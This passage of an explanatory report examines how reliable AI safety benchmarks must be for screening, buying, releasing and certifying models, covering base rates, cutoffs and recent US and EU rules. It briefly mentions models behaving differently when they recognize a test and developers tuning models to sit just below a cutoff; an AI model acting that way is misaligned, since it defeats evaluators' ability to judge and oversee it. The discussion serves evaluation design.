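| 0.50 | 57% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 68% | 82% |
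| 0.80 | 74% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 93% |

Rankings become steadily more accurate as reliability rises, with no jump at any of the customary thresholds. At a reliability of 0.80, which many researchers would call good, a quarter of those ranked in the top fifth belong lower down. Most of them are near misses, since only about 1 percent of the top-ranked group is truly below average. At a reliability of 0.25, 22 percent of that group is truly below average.

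A fixed mark is also a problem because reliability depends on what is being measured. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that made mistakes on 4.72 percent of its verdicts. A common reliability coefficient for this judge ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers it graded differed in quality. Zhu notes that one published paper sets 0.7 as the minimum reliability for a model to be fit to grade answers. The same judge could fall far below that mark with one set of answers and just below it with another.

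### How many flagged models are unsafe

The share of approved models that are unsafe also depends on how common unsafe models are among those tested. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, and the test misclassifies 25 percent of each group. It flags 75 unsafe models and 225 safe ones, so a quarter of the flagged models are unsafe. It passes 675 safe models and 25 unsafe ones, so 3.6 percent of the approved models are unsafe.

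If p is the share of unsafe models, m the false-pass rate and f the false-fail rate, the share of approved models that are unsafe is:

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

| Unsafe models before testing | Both error rates | Flagged models that are unsafe | Approved models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 0.05% |

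When unsafe models are rare, most flagged models are safe even if the test is accurate. A flag is therefore a good reason to retest a model but a poor reason to ban it. An approval can also seem more impressive than it is when nearly all the models were safe before testing, as 99 percent were in the third row.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the example with 100 unsafe models, the unsafe share of approved models falls from 3.6 to 1.2 percent if the regulator gives the 700 approved models a second such test, with the same error rates, and approves only those that pass again. If both tests use the same lenient scorer, or if their questions leaked to the same developers, the second test may pass most of the unsafe models that passed the first.

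### A reliable order and a reliable score

A test can be reliable for a company choosing between models but not for a certifier deciding whether a model meets a fixed standard. Suppose three models score 84, 81 and 77 on one set of questions, and 78, 75 and 71 on a slightly harder set. The order is the same, but if the pass mark is 80, two models pass on the first set and none on the second.

In generalizability theory, rankings and fixed standards have separate coefficients. Kishore recommends the ranking coefficient for ordering and correlating scores, and the absolute coefficient, also called the dependability coefficient, for cut scores. Hardy and colleagues give the absolute coefficient for models tested in several scaffolds:

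$$\text{absolute reliability} = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_I + V_{MI}}{n_I} + \dfrac{V_S + V_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{V_{IS} + V_R}{n_S\,n_I}}$$

The letters have the same meanings as in the ranking formula. The new terms, V_I, V_S and V_IS, cover differences in item difficulty, in scaffold quality and in how well each scaffold suits particular items. These differences affect all models equally, so they cancel out in a ranking, but they can move every model across a pass mark. Absolute reliability can therefore never be higher than ranking reliability.

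In the worked example used earlier, the variances were 1 for models, 0.5 for model by scaffold, 2 for model by item and 3.3 for the residual. Suppose the new terms are 3 for items, 0.6 for scaffolds and 0.5 for item by scaffold. With 100 items, the results are:

| Claim | Scaffolds tested | Reliability for ranking | Reliability against a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the model in any reasonable scaffold | 1 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
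| About the model in any reasonable scaffold | 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| About the model in one chosen scaffold | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Certifying a model in the exact software that people will use is therefore much easier than certifying it for every use. But if the developer or a customer changes that software, the certificate may no longer be valid.

Hardy and colleagues found that absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks. On several, absolute reliability stayed near zero even when adding tasks made the ranking more reliable. They conclude that these benchmarks contain too little signal for reliable absolute scores. They call this analysis illustrative, partly because it treats pass-or-fail results as ordinary numbers.

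The gap also appears when language models do the grading. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models rated the text of calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment. The average of the seven ratings had a mean reliability of 0.84 for ranking the calls but 0.72 for absolute scores. Twelve measures reached 0.70 for ranking, and nine did for absolute scores. Some models gave higher scores than others, which affected the ranking less than the absolute scores.

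If a certifier kept using the same questions, developers would eventually train on them, but new questions could be harder or easier than the old ones. School testing companies deal with this problem when they write a new test each year. They include some questions from an earlier test, compare how pupils do on them, and adjust the new scale to match. AI certifiers could do this too, as long as the shared questions stayed secret.

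### Reliability is not the chance of a correct decision

The risk of misjudging a model depends on how close its true score is to the pass mark. Even an absolute coefficient doesn't show how often a certifier will be right about a particular model, because it describes a group of models on average. If the standard error is 3 points and the pass mark is 80, a model with a true score of 82 will fail about a quarter of the time, while one with a true score of 90 will almost never fail.

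A version of the coefficient for pass marks takes distance from the mark into account but has a similar limitation. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers, whose correct verdicts were already known, against lists of ten points. With pass marks from four to seven points, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision 90 to 96 percent of the time, but the pass-mark coefficient was only 0.52 to 0.74. Zhu calculated a coefficient of 0.54 to 0.68 for the correct verdicts themselves, so even a perfect judge would have looked mediocre to anyone who read the coefficient as an accuracy rate.

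Zhu recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with known correct ones and reporting false accepts and false rejects separately. The judge in this experiment gave answers credit for 10.4 percent of the points they had left out and missed 0.1 percent of the points they had included. Five of the 130 checklist items produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove many of them. These results come from one judge and 180 usable answers. Still, a safety tester would learn much more from the two error rates than from a coefficient, because a judge that is mostly too lenient endangers the public more than one that is too strict.

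### Where to put the cutoff

If a false pass does more harm than a false fail, the cutoff should be stricter. Let q be the probability that a model is unsafe, given its test results and how common unsafe models are. Approving it has an expected cost of q times the cost of a false pass. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false fail. If a false pass costs K times as much as a false fail, approval is the better choice only if:

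$$q < \frac{1}{1+K}$$

If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the regulator should approve any model that is more likely safe than not. If a false pass is 99 times as bad, the regulator should approve only models with less than a 1 percent chance of being unsafe. In the example where 3.6 percent of the models that passed were unsafe, approving them makes sense only if a false pass is less than 27 times as bad as a false fail.

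This rule can be converted into a pass mark. Suppose the models' true safety scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance V, a model must truly score at least S to be safe enough, and the test has absolute reliability R. The regulator should then approve models that score at least:

$$\text{cutoff} = \mu + \frac{S - \mu + z\sqrt{V(1-R)}}{R}$$

Here z is the point on a bell curve with a share 1/(1 + K) of the area above it. The table uses a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, and sets the standard at 80, so half of the models truly meet it.

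| Reliability | Cutoff if the costs are equal | Cutoff if a false pass costs 9 times as much | Cutoff if it costs 99 times as much | Models approved at the strictest cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 96.4 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 30% |

A regulator can make cautious decisions with an unreliable test, but only by rejecting nearly all the good models along with the bad ones. Developers gain from a more reliable test because more of their safe models will pass. Staiger and Rockoff used the same reasoning to recommend dismissing most beginning teachers, since they judged that keeping a poor teacher does more harm than dismissing a good one.

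Statistics can't determine K. A developer loses sales from a false fail, while the public bears much of the harm from a false pass, so a developer who chooses K will probably set it low. This is a reason for someone else to set the cutoff before anyone knows the results.

### Rare and severe harms

No reliability coefficient is enough for harms that are both rare and severe. Suppose model A gives dangerous help once in a million requests and model B once in 100,000. On a benchmark of 500 typical requests, both models will get perfect scores more than 99 percent of the time, so the benchmark can't separate them even though B gives dangerous help ten times as often. If every model on the leaderboard gets a perfect score, the scores have no variation and the coefficient can't be calculated.

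A model with a perfect score could also still cause a lot of harm. If it does nothing harmful on n independent, typical requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

| Requests tested without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 170 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A service that handles 10 million requests a day with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 100 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures are. People who want dangerous help try different wordings until one works, so even testing 300,000 ordinary requests may show little about what a determined attacker could get.

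The rule for weighing the two errors also fails at this extreme. If a false pass is a million times as harmful as a false fail, a regulator should approve a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about one in a million. A bell-curve calculation might produce such a number, but the calculation is much more likely than that to be wrong, because the scorer might be faulty or the model might behave differently when it recognizes a test.

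Other evidence is more useful here. Experts can try to break a model's safeguards. Testers can check whether the model can do the dangerous task at all, since a model that can't do it doesn't need to refuse. Developers can also limit who has access and watch for misuse after release. None of this gives certainty, but it can reveal a serious danger that an average score would hide.

### What official rules ask for

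The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the models that pose the greatest risks. Developers who sign it agree to define risk levels in advance, leave a safety margin, and run valid, reproducible evaluations. They must also generally involve independent evaluators. The safety margin has much the same purpose as the stricter cutoffs above, but the code sets no minimum reliability.

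The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark testing in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are preliminary and voluntary, and cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. Executive Gov reports that evaluators following the draft should give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. NIST's announcement does not include a pass mark or minimum reliability.

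In a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that generalized linear mixed models, the family of methods that Hardy and colleagues used, often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In November 2026, NIST also requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about how much AI adds to what people can do. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

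Guidance on running a test doesn't necessarily help anyone decide what to do with the result. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. It also leaves out some of the tests that matter most for severe harms, namely attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too.

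The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Buyers and the public can't learn from an unpublished framework how much evidence supports an approval.

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a separate White House accord. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to these dates, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

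| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

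*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." The January standards are internal, and the published commitments don't specify how accurate the monitoring must be. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

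The EU code, NIST's announcements and the published terms of the accord contain no reliability figure. This is partly sensible, because a single figure would be too strict for some decisions and too lenient for others. But an official rule could require testers to publish their false-pass and false-fail rates and to say what a score is meant to measure.

### A graded proposal

The proposal below is an inference from the evidence on teachers and models, and no official body has adopted it. Its reliability figures are judgments, like Nunnally's, and are meant as starting points.

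| Decision | Claim the evidence must support | Rough minimum reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: which models to examine more closely | Flagged models are more likely to be unsafe than others | 0.5 for ranking |
| Choosing: which model to buy or use | One model is better for this buyer's tasks, in this buyer's scaffold | 0.8 for ranking |
| Release: whether to offer a system to users | This version, in this scaffold, meets a limit set in advance | 0.9 against a fixed standard |
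| Certification: whether to vouch for a system to the public | The same, confirmed independently and on unseen questions | 0.95 against a fixed standard |

**Screening** can use a weak test because a false fail leads only to a second test. The cutoff should catch most unsafe models, even if it flags many safe ones. In the example with 1,000 models and error rates of 25 percent, a cutoff that misses 10 percent of the unsafe models would flag about 516 models, including 426 safe ones. About 2 percent of the remaining 484 would be unsafe. The tester should also examine a random sample of those 484 to estimate how many unsafe models the screen misses. Developers who train their models to stay just below the cutoff could then no longer be sure of avoiding a closer look.

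**Choosing** a model requires a more reliable ranking, but mistakes usually do little harm because the models a buyer is most likely to confuse are nearly equal. If McCaffrey and colleagues' result for teachers also holds for AI models, a ranking with a reliability of 0.5 gives a buyer about 71 percent of the possible gain from choosing well, and a reliability of 0.8 gives about 89 percent. A buyer whose ranking falls short of 0.8 can still compare two finalists directly on tasks from their own work. If the confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero, it is reasonable to decide on price or speed.

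Release depends on a fixed limit for the harmful-response rate, so being safer than a competitor is not enough. The whole confidence interval for that rate should be below the limit, and the developer should know how often the scorer wrongly passes a harmful response. Each type of harm needs its own result, because the single combined score that Gringras warns against can hide a bad result for privacy behind a good one for bias. Publishing a model's weights for download should meet the standard for certification, because the developer can't take them back. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can start with a few users and withdraw it if problems appear.

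Certification is the strongest claim, because people who can't test a model will rely on it. An independent body should set the limit, keep the questions secret, and name the exact version and scaffold it tested. The certificate should lapse when either changes in a way that could affect safety. The certifier should also publish its estimated error rates for systems near the pass mark, where most mistakes happen. On Hardy and colleagues' evidence, nobody could responsibly use the nine agent benchmarks they studied to certify a model for use in any scaffold.

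For severe harms, a decision to release or certify a model also needs the separate evidence described above, no matter how high the coefficient is. A model that passes every benchmark but gives an expert attacker usable instructions for a weapon should fail.

The auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire could start by checking responses that an automated judge marked safe. They could draw 300 of these at random and have qualified people grade them without seeing the judge's verdict. If the graders found no harmful responses, the auditors could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the judge's safe verdicts were wrong.
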